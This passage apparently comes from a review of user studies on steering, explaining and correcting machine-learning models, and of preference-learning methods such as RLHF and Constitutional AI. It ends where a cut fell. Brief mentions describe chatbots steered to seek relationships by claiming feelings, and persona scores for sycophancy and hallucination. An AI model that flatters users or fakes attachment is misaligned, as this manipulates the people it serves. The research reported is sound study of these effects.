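The success rate is a poor measure of how useful the tool is. Both faults were visible in the picture, the correct label was on the screen, and participants could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched it. One person fixed the first task in four attempts without recognising the problem or the component responsible. Since everyone succeeded, the study can't show whether the labels or the attributions helped, or whether a plain list of sliders would have worked just as well. One participant asked for a fault they couldn't identify just by looking at the picture.

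The second task always followed the first, so the drop from 2.1 attempts to 1.5 may only reflect practice or an easier task. The sliders also always came after the list, when participants had spent longer with the images and knew the tool better. That experience could account for some of the change in how they reasoned and what they trusted. Giving half of them the sliders from the start would have helped to separate its effect from that of the sliders.

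Participants could also use the sliders without understanding them. Only one of the eight realised that −1 removes a component and 1 doubles it. Others thought they were adjusting the model's weights or retraining it. This did no harm in a short test, but in real use, someone who thinks they have changed the weights may believe they have fixed the model, even though the same fault will affect the next image.

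### Finding the right component

SemanticLens lists the components that matter for one image. Someone who starts with an idea, such as "plants", must first find a matching component, and the autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers have more than 400,000 components in total. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this search. It suggests a clearer wording for the query, shows which layers have the most components with matching labels, and arranges one layer's components on a map by meaning. The user can then test a component on their own sentences and steer the model with it.

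A search for "plant" shows why those tests matter. It led to a component labelled as referring to plants and related topics. The tool also plots how strongly each sample text activates a component against how well the text fits the label. One sample activated the component strongly but fitted the label badly, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The component was evidently responding to the word as well as the idea. Turning it up still filled a story about a garden with botanical vocabulary, so it worked as a control for that story.

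In another search, a component related to heroic films responded to entertainment series such as Harry Potter but not to Hercules. A user who wanted the model to write about heroes in general would have needed a different component.

Twelve computer science students used the tool to find the component most relevant to negative emotions, then explored a subject of their choice. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, with 4.58 for the view that let them steer. Li and colleagues did not compare the tool with any other or report whether the students found good components. The ratings therefore show that the students liked the tool but provide little evidence of how well it works. One student said that steering sometimes took several attempts to reveal anything.

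### A forecast of a chatbot's character

Some people write instructions for their own chatbots and learn only later how these behave. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used activations to give them a forecast. Their program runs the instructions through Llama 3.2 3B, takes the activation a at the last token, and measures how far it points along the persona vector b for each trait:

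s = a · b / ‖b‖

With a = (3, 4) and b = (2, 0), the score is 6/2 = 3. The program rescales the scores and draws them as wedges around a circle, with longer wedges for stronger traits. Users can see the scores but can change them only by rewriting the instructions.

Eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted how it would behave before some of them saw the forecast. For 11 of 15 traits, their predictions differed significantly from the forecast's scores. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge the chatbots they design, but the scores are also predictions, and their accuracy varies by trait. In a check on artificially written instructions, the intended level of a trait explained 73 to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, such as empathy and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. People may therefore have been right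 in some cases where they disagreed with the scores about whether a chatbot would make things up.

People who saw the forecast trusted their chatbot more but did not revise their instructions more often. This is worrying for a safety tool, because if the display had helped people notice unwanted traits, at least some of them would probably have changed their instructions.

### What readers notice

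A slider is of little use if people can't perceive its effect. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered texts from a variant of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 people rated 48 texts for all six emotions and for clarity, on scales from 0 to 7. The participants did not steer anything themselves.

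| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed five of the six emotions, but surprise didn't increase. Above a strength of about 0.15, the texts generally became less clear, though those expressing joy and sadness stayed clear at higher strengths than those expressing disgust. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then declined, so moving a slider to its maximum can produce less of the labeled emotion than a lower setting.

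Steering also changed emotions that the labels didn't name. When the researchers steered towards fear, readers saw more sadness as well, and steering towards anger also raised disgust and sadness. An automatic classifier mostly did not detect this spread, although its ratings of the target emotion rose and fell much as people's did. A developer who tested a "fear" slider only with the classifier would have thought it more precise than it was for readers. The exception was steering towards anger, where the classifier did detect the spread to disgust. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for disgust rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5, while its score for anger rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2.

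Readers disagreed a lot when rating the same text. The average rating from ten readers was fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise, but a single reader's rating was not. A slider set for the average reader will feel too strong to some users and too weak to others, so there is a reason to let users adjust it themselves.

### First impressions and later effects

People usually judge a setting within minutes, as they did in the study by Bo and colleagues. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that followed people for a month. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 70B to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, for example by joking, claiming feelings or disclosing things about itself. The steering strength ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to 1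 (very warm). They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28 on this scale.

Of the 3,534 participants in Kirk and colleagues' study, 2,028 talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest had a single conversation. The researchers chose the steering strength at random and gave participants no slider to change it. They used steering instead of a prompt partly because users would find it harder to override by typing. This is an advantage in an experiment, but the person whose calibration went wrong in the other study would have had no way to correct it.

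Moderately warm versions of the chatbot were more popular than very warm or cold ones. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Over the month, people felt less understood by the chatbot and sadder at the end of a conversation, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. The four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their mental or social wellbeing.

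People may therefore choose a warmer setting on the first day than they would after a month. With a slider, they might turn the warmth down as the appeal fades, or leave it where it is because they have become attached. Participants in this study couldn't adjust the warmth, so the study can't show which is more likely. But its results suggest that satisfaction after a single session, the usual measure in this field, is a poor guide to whether a control is good for its users.

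### Controls in commercial chatbots

Apart from the model Kirk and colleagues used, the language models in these studies were small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. All of them were open, because steering requires access to activations. No one has tested whether people would benefit as much from steering today's leading chatbots, which follow typed requests far better.

The controls in those products work differently. In ChatGPT, for example, users can write standing instructions and adjust the style of the replies. *ChatGPT Personality Settings* (2026), a guide on the lifestyle blog Life Happens!, covers settings for tone, warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and structure. These settings resemble the sliders in the experiments, but users can't tell from them whether the company implements them through hidden instructions, training or something else.

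Other controls limit what the system may do or keep. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe automatic tasks that respond to new emails or messages. Actions that need approval wait until the user has reviewed them, and users can delete stored browsing data.

ChatGPT's memory comes closest to TalkTuner's dashboard, since it holds what the system has concluded about a person. It began as a list of stored facts that users could read and delete. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version called Dreaming that combines information from many conversations. According to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026), Dreaming also updates memories over time to keep them relevant, so users don't have to correct old entries themselves.

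The new memory is harder to inspect. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the profile includes things the user never typed and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (Tech Times, 2026) points out that deleting a conversation doesn't remove the memories derived from it, so a user could delete the chat where they mentioned an illness and still get answers that take it into account.

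People can avoid the profile by opening a temporary chat, which by default uses no memories or standing instructions. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that users can now personalise a temporary chat, but only before they send the first message. OpenAI may keep a copy of either kind of temporary chat for 30 days. In rare high-risk situations, its safety systems can draw on limited context from earlier conversations.

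None of these controls shows what the model infers from the conversation in progress, such as the guesses about gender and class that TalkTuner made visible. Users can partly test for such inferences by asking for the same holiday plan in two temporary chats and mentioning a different income in each. This shows how the chatbot responds to a stated income, but not what it assumes about users who haven't mentioned theirs.

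## Does guidance add anything to explanation?

Someone who can change a model's reasons and watch the result may understand the model better than someone who only reads about them. For example, the earlier unit responds to "ice" and "score" together, and only a user who deletes one of the words finds out that the whole effect disappears. Guidance also lets people contribute what they know, as when the owner of an inbox rules out the sender's name. Having a say may also make people more willing to use a system. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites psychological studies in which people trusted a team leader more for considering their input, and trusted less when others ignored it.

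Testing this idea requires an experiment that varies guidance while keeping the explanation the same. In the EluciDebug study, people were offered both explanation and guidance or neither, and SemanticLens users always got the explanation first and the sliders later. Other experiments separate the two more clearly, but their results depend on what they measured.

### Satisfaction

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments, each with 180 people, that varied explanation and feedback independently. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and decided whether a program that separates hockey messages from baseball messages was worth using. For half of them, the program highlighted the three words whose probabilities differed most between the two sports. In each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or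 corrected the program's labels, and a third named the three words that should count and the sport each one indicated.

In the first experiment, the program was a naive Bayes classifier trained on only 16 emails. It was 76.5% accurate on test emails and misfiled five of the 20 that participants reviewed. It did not learn during the session, and the researchers told participants that it would use their feedback afterwards. Any effect on satisfaction therefore came from giving feedback, not from using a better program. The table shows how many participants agreed, at least slightly, that using the program would frustrate them.

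| | No feedback | Feedback on labels | Feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations made people more frustrated, and feedback made them less frustrated. When people could give feedback by naming words, the share who were frustrated fell by 27 percentage points without explanations and by 25 points with them, and the interaction was not significant. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.094, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.94.) Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to be especially frustrating when they exposed faults that people couldn't fix, in which case feedback should have helped most where there was an explanation. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the program's poor quality, which the highlighted words made obvious, rather than their lack of control.

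Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanation and feedback together because explanation alone was the most frustrating condition, although feedback alone was the least frustrating. Their explanations may have been unusually irritating because the method could highlight words that pointed to the sport the model had not predicted.

The second experiment used a classifier that was trained on 200 emails and was 94.4% accurate. Frustration averaged 2.6 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.9 in the first experiment, so there was much less of it for feedback to relieve. Neither explanation nor feedback changed it significantly. People still rated the ability to give feedback as very important, at 6.3 out of 7.

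Explanations also seem to have disappointed people who were labelling training data. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, studied active learning, in which a model picks the examples it is least sure about and asks a person to label them. All 36 participants guided the model this way, and only the explanation varied. They read descriptions of people from census data and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the description, another also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw both, plus a chart of the five features that contributed most to the prediction. Satisfaction averaged 4.1 out of 5 in the description-only group and 3.2 in the group that saw explanations. With 12 people in each group, the overall difference between the three groups was only marginally significant.

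Guidance can be annoying too. *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020), the dissertation that includes the email experiments, also compared three programs that sort documents into topics and let users revise the topics. Users disliked slow updates most, followed by programs that didn't follow their changes. They were divided on unexpected changes elsewhere in the model, because some liked the interesting information these changes turned up.

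### Trust

With the weak email classifier, explanations lowered trust and both kinds of feedback raised it. With the strong one, trust depended on how explanation and feedback were combined. People who had to name important words without seeing which words the program relied on trusted it less than people who had neither explanation nor feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without understanding why the program needs it.

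Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving a program feedback could reduce people's trust in it. In their 2020 experiment, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone judged whether the boxes were right, and about half also corrected them by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the program would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it "updated". They had actually prepared all the boxes in advance, with 18 errors in total. Over the three rounds, the error rate fell for some participants, rose for others, and stayed at 20% for the rest.

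People who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust a program that improved after their corrections. They think people remember mistakes better than successes because fixing a mistake takes time and effort. There is a hint of the same effect in the email experiment with the weak classifier, where people who named words rated the program as less accurate than people who gave no feedback, although they trusted it more.

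A follow-up makes the drop in trust look less certain. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, added new groups to test whether believing that the program was learning made a difference, and found no significant effect. In this enlarged study of 107 people, correcting the boxes no longer had a significant effect on trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050), although the abstract says that feedback lowered both. Two of the four groups came from the original experiment, so this was not an independent replication.

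Two further experiments in the 2026 paper test more directly what guidance adds, because every participant saw an explanation. A program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most. Some participants believed they were only checking the program's quality. A second group corrected its labels, believing this would help retrain it, and a third did the same but also replaced the five words with their own list. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment, one with 144 crowd workers and the other with 94 students.

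Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between the face and passage results to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box repairs an obvious mistake, while choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like teaching. Subjectivity is a plausible cause, but the passages also came with explanations and the faces did not. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they never varied subjectivity within one experiment.

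There is some evidence that explanations help people who guide a model judge how far to trust it. Each participant in the census experiment taught two models, one that had just started learning and one close to its best. People who saw explanations rated their trust in the early model at 2.4 out of 5 and in the better model at 3.0. People who saw only the descriptions gave ratings of 3.1 and 3.0. So explanations lowered trust in the early model but did not raise it in the better one.

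### Understanding

People can give a model feedback without understanding how it learns. At the end of their first experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues showed participants an email that the weak classifier had misfiled and asked where it would put the same email now. Of those who had given feedback, 82% reasonably expected the classifier to get it right this time, but so did 53% of the 60 who had given none. One of them believed that "these programs get better as they function". Only 13% of the 60 pointed out that the program had nothing to learn from.

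Explanations did not correct this misconception, since they did not significantly change how much people expected the program to improve. With the strong classifier, people who saw explanations said they understood the program better, while feedback made no difference to this rating. People often overestimate their own understanding, so these self-ratings may be too high.

Participants in the textbook experiments also wrongly believed that the program was improving. Its accuracy stayed at 80%, but their estimates rose over the three rounds whether or not they gave feedback. The students also thought the highlighted words had become more relevant. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people were adjusting their ideas to fit the program's reasoning. If so, longer contact with explanations can lead people to think a model has improved when it hasn't.

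More recent studies often give people control over the explanation instead of the model. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people explanations of image classifiers, made with methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. One group could question a chatbot trained to answer questions about them, another used the standard version of the same chatbot, and a third read written material about the explanations. The first group improved most in comprehension and in using explanations to choose the best classifier.

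Being able to ask questions can also make people too confident. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a conversation about a model with a dashboard of explanations. People understood the model better and trusted it more with the conversation, but they over-relied on the model with either one. Conversations run by language-model agents made the over-reliance worse. He and Aishwarya suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more fully than they do.

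### Decisions

Guidance could improve decisions by revealing when a model's answer is fragile. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CHM-Corr, a classifier for 200 bird species. CHM-Corr finds the 50 training photographs most similar to a new one, divides each picture into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and bases its answer on how well the patches match. The ordinary explanation shows five training photographs of the predicted species, with the matching patches marked.

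The interactive version, CHM-Corr++, also lets the user select which patches the classifier compares. In one example, the classifier compared only patches from a bird's body and labeled the bird a summer tanager. When the user added the beak, the label correctly changed to cardinal.

Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept or reject a classifier's first answer for a photograph. That answer was wrong for half of the photographs in the pool, so guessing would succeed half of the time. Participants were right 72.68% of the time with a static explanation and 73.57% when they could also choose patches. Even when they could choose patches, they accepted about 40% of the classifier's wrong answers, as they did with the static explanation. By a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, the results are compatible with anything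 from a loss of almost 5 points from choosing patches to a gain of more than 6.

The task also didn't measure much of what guidance might achieve. A user who adds the beak, sees the answer change to cardinal, and rejects "summer tanager" gets credit for one correct decision. So does a user who has no idea what the bird is but rejects "summer tanager" because the matching photographs look wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether people and the classifier together would name more birds correctly. It also didn't test whether people who chose patches became better at predicting what the classifier would do.

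What people did after their edits is more informative than the averages:

| First answer | After the user changed the patches | Correct decisions about the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.43% |

Participants seem to have treated a stable answer as a reliable one, which helped when the classifier was right and hurt when it was wrong. Even when their edits had produced the right species, they accepted the original wrong answer about a third of the time. They were experts in machine learning but probably not in birds, so many may have been unable to tell which answer was correct.

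Nguyen and colleagues offer two other reasons for the result. The birds were mostly large and centred, so the classifier was usually already using the right part of the picture. And when it couldn't recognise a bird, choosing different patches couldn't help. They expect editing to be more useful in cluttered scenes.

The sparrow and email experiments by Bogani and colleagues also found no average gain from making a model's concepts editable. But in the group that could edit, sparrow classifications were right 88% of the time with at least one edit and 79% without. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. People may have edited the sparrows whose features they could see most clearly, so editing may not explain all of the 9-point difference.

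In the sparrow experiment, people who could edit concepts were also more confident in their decisions than people who worked alone. Seeing the model's answer by itself, or with concepts that could not be edited, did not raise confidence significantly. Overall trust in the model did not differ between the groups that used it. However, in both experiments, people who had actually edited concepts were less inclined than people who saw only the answer to agree that the model could outperform a novice. Bogani and colleagues think that finding wrong concepts may have undermined these people's trust. Something similar happened to the people who corrected boxes around faces.

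Interactive explanations have helped people find mistakes in language models' reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some read ordinary text. Others stepped through the same reasoning as highlighted text, as simplified program code, or as a graph that linked each quantity to the next. Students who used the graph identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read ordinary text.

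The paper gives more prominence to how often students correctly judged whether a whole solution was right, which was 85.6% with the graph and 73.5% with the text. This measure is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90%. Finding the faulty step is a better test, but the interactive versions also added colours, a summary of the problem and a clearer layout, any of which could explain part of the gain. Students could move through the reasoning but couldn't change a step and see what happened to the answer, so the study is about better explanation, not guidance.

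### The model after correction

Users' corrections can improve a model even when they don't help the users themselves. After their experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to the classifier. They added the labels to the training data. They raised each chosen word's weight by 20% for the sport the participant had named and lowered it by 20% for the other sport.

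| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After feedback on labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After feedback on words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Twenty new labels more than doubled the weak classifier's training data but increased the strong one's by only a tenth, so the strong classifier's smaller gain is not surprising. Seeing explanations changed the results by less than 0.2 points. Most people already know that "inning" belongs to baseball and could say so without seeing the classifier's words.

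Explanations did influence which words people chose. With the strong classifier, 52% of the words named by people who saw explanations were among the program's own top three, compared with 40% for people who didn't see them. With the weak classifier, the shares were 28% and 21%. The highlights may have reminded people of good words, or drawn them towards words the program already used.

In the census experiment, people's judgments were more clearly drawn towards the model's predictions, an effect Ghai and colleagues call anchoring. People who saw explanations agreed with the beginner's predictions 62.9% of the time and with the better model's 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% and 47.9% for people who labelled without seeing any prediction. Anchoring did not make the labels significantly less accurate, and the models ended up about equally good in all three groups. But when people are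 asked for a label because the model's prediction is uncertain, a label that partly repeats that prediction is less useful than an independent one.

Explanations, in turn, let people give more specific feedback about the model. Nine of the 12 people who saw them commented on particular features or weights, and one was "not sure why females would be rated negatively". People who saw only predictions mostly named features they considered important, because they couldn't know which ones the model had used. People also rated explanations higher when the model's prediction was right, so a program could learn from the ratings. The researchers did not train a model on these comments or ratings, so it is unknown how much either would have helped.

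### When a correction helps

Model quality and users' knowledge explain much of this pattern. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the user and the model disagree on a share d of the cases. If the user is right in a share q of those disagreements, following the user instead of the model changes the accuracy by

d × (2q − 1)

Suppose the user and the model disagree on 20 emails in 100, and the user's labels replace the model's. If the user is right about 18 of them, the replacements fix 18 errors and introduce two, so accuracy rises by 16 points. If the user is right about ten, accuracy stays the same, and if only eight, it falls by 4 points. Training the model on the corrections also affects other emails, so the size of the change will differ, but corrections that are mostly wrong are unlikely to help.

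Participants in the email experiments labelled about 91% of the messages correctly and only 1% incorrectly, and were unsure about the rest, so when they disagreed with the weak classifier, they were nearly always right. The strong classifier misfiled only two of the 20 emails they reviewed, so they had much less to correct. In the census experiment, people were right about only 54 to 59% of the examples that the better model chose, partly because it picked hard ones. Twenty of their labels changed the better model's accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. The beginner model gained 12 to 14 points from labels that were 62 to 67% correct.

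The table compares the effects of guidance and explanation on each outcome in these experiments.

| Outcome | Adding guidance | Adding explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Less frustration with a weak model, no clear effect with a strong one (Smith-Renner and colleagues) | More frustration with a weak model; less satisfied labellers (Ghai and colleagues) |
| Trust | Higher with the weak email model, unchanged for textbook passages, lower for faces in the 2020 study (Honeycutt and colleagues) | Lower with the weak email model; more caution about a beginner among labellers |
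| Understanding | No clear effect on how well people felt they understood | Better self-rated understanding with the strong email model |
| Decisions | No average gain for birds (Nguyen and colleagues), sparrows or fraudulent emails; a possible gain for people who edit (Bogani and colleagues) | Concepts helped people reject wrong answers about fraudulent emails |
| Model accuracy | 7 to 10 points higher for the weak email model, about 1 point for the strong one | No difference |

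The clearest benefit of guidance is that users who know the subject can make a weak model more accurate. Its effect on people's own decisions is less certain, partly because the experiments often gave control to people who knew little about the task. Bogani and colleagues see some evidence in the blackjack study by Furby and colleagues that editing concepts helps more when the model is less accurate. But that evidence is weak because each condition had only 13 people, and participants had to set yes-or-no concepts with continuous sliders.

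Users also need to know that there is something to correct. Anyone who follows sport can say which words matter in a hockey email without seeing which words the classifier uses. The plant physiologist in the sugar beet study knew that the agar was irrelevant, but had no reason to mention it until the heat maps showed that the network relied on it. Explanation probably adds most to guidance when the model relies on a hidden shortcut like this one. None of these experiments compared whether people could repair such a fault with and without an explanation.

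## Putting users' values into model behaviour

Most corrections in those experiments concerned facts, such as whether an email was about hockey or a bird was a cardinal, but many requests to a chatbot have no right answer. In an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Developers teach language models to handle such requests mainly by training them on people's choices between answers and on written principles. Both methods usually produce one set of values for everybody, so some researchers have looked for methods that preserve the disagreement.

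### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score, called its reward. Researchers usually connect rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model. If the rewards of two answers are r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person picks a is

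P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

This is the function that turned the hockey classifier's total into a probability, applied to the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and equal rewards give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

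The formula has no term for the person choosing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which aids low-income students.

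Suppose 80% of users prefer other content. The reward for other content will be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the chatbot will learn to leave the grant out. But suppose reading about the grant makes the answer 1 point less useful to a high-income student and 10 points more useful to a low-income student. Including it would raise average usefulness by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. The comparisons can't show this because they record which answer people prefer, not how much it matters to them.

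### One reward for two groups

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are religious and half are not, and there are four possible replies to the grieving person. Each user picks whichever reply they value more.

| Reply | Value to religious users | Value to secular users | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious comfort | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Secular comfort | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1/2 |
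| A brief "sorry for your loss" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| A list of helplines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards rank answers by the last column if every pair is equally likely to be compared. This ranking method is an old voting rule called the Borda count. The brief condolence therefore gets the highest reward, mostly because everyone prefers it to the helplines, although neither group values it much. With information about each user's group, a model could give everyone a reply worth 10.

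The Borda count can also overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins seven of the pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so a model trained on these votes would lean towards red even though three of the five people like blue best. If those three falsely claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to four votes and blue would win with six. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

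Better counting rules exist. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reweighting the comparisons can make the result respect a consistent majority, so blue would win. Reweighting wouldn't help the low-income students, who are outvoted four to one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the classic impossibility theorems about voting as a warning that no rule will meet every reasonable demand at once.

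Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction users can lose when a model is trained with a single reward. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average divided by the average the method delivers in the worst case. It depends on β, which measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at this β, so users may get as little as 40% of the satisfaction they could have had.

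Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, reaches this limit. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when training penalises departures from the model's original behaviour. Real chatbots may lose much less than these worst cases.

### Whose choices count

The result also depends on who makes the comparisons. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models from 2023. Participants first described what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked each to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants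 rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest.

In the American sample, even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance. Some of the variation must come from people being inconsistent, but Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone.

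They also simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew a group at random, found the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited the wider population. Groups of ten tended to choose worse than groups of 100, and groups of men chose worse for Americans as a whole than mixed groups did. When 100 white people chose, the average American was slightly better off than with a representative group but non-white people were worse off, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white group.

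What people said they wanted was only weakly related to what they rewarded in conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task or the models may explain some of this gap. Still, a model trained on people's choices could differ from one trained on the same people's stated principles.

### Preferences that the choices leave out

People can express a preference only among the answers they are shown. To find out whether models offer enough variety, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers. Two expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular, or security and self-expression, and the third was balanced. The fourth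 was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. For 41% of people, average scores fell within the range that the models covered. Many of the other 59% may have been close to that range, since scores clustered around the balanced middle, so the result doesn't mean that they disliked the models' answers. The main analysis left out every case in which someone had picked the ordinary Llama answer.

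The lack of variety is a more serious problem for training. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in one go raised these shares to 60% and 53%. The researchers then tried to train Llama models to favour each kind of value. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals about as often as chance, while those trained on varied sets won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, but not that people would like the trained models.

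Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people chose among the same answers, so researchers can see how a group's preferences divide. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in words.

### From written principles to training

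Training a reward model on comparisons spreads the values over its weights, where nobody can read them or object to a particular one. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, starts instead from a list of principles called a constitution. A model writes two answers to a prompt and picks between them using an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. The values still end up in weights, but people can read the list and argue about it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents this as an advantage over RLHF, which relies on what it calls "opaque choices by crowdworkers".

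A readable principle may still have little effect on the model. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how far a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. Principles can also conflict. A model told to be honest and kind has to weigh the two when a user shows it a bad poem, and a short list of principles doesn't settle how to weigh them.

Anthropic's current constitution for its model Claude is much longer. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast, discuss how the company uses this 20,000-word document both in supervised learning, where a model imitates good answers, and in reinforcement learning. Other developers call such a document a model specification. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one way of turning the text into training examples:

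1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, Claude writes messages in which a user asks for help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and then improves them.
3. Claude drafts a reply, following an instruction to act in line with the constitution.
4. Claude rereads the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrites the reply to fit it better.
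5. The model in training learns from the rewritten replies.

A user who dislikes how Claude handles copyright can read the relevant section and criticise it. But the examples also contain Claude's interpretation of that section, which the user never sees.

### A constitution written by the public

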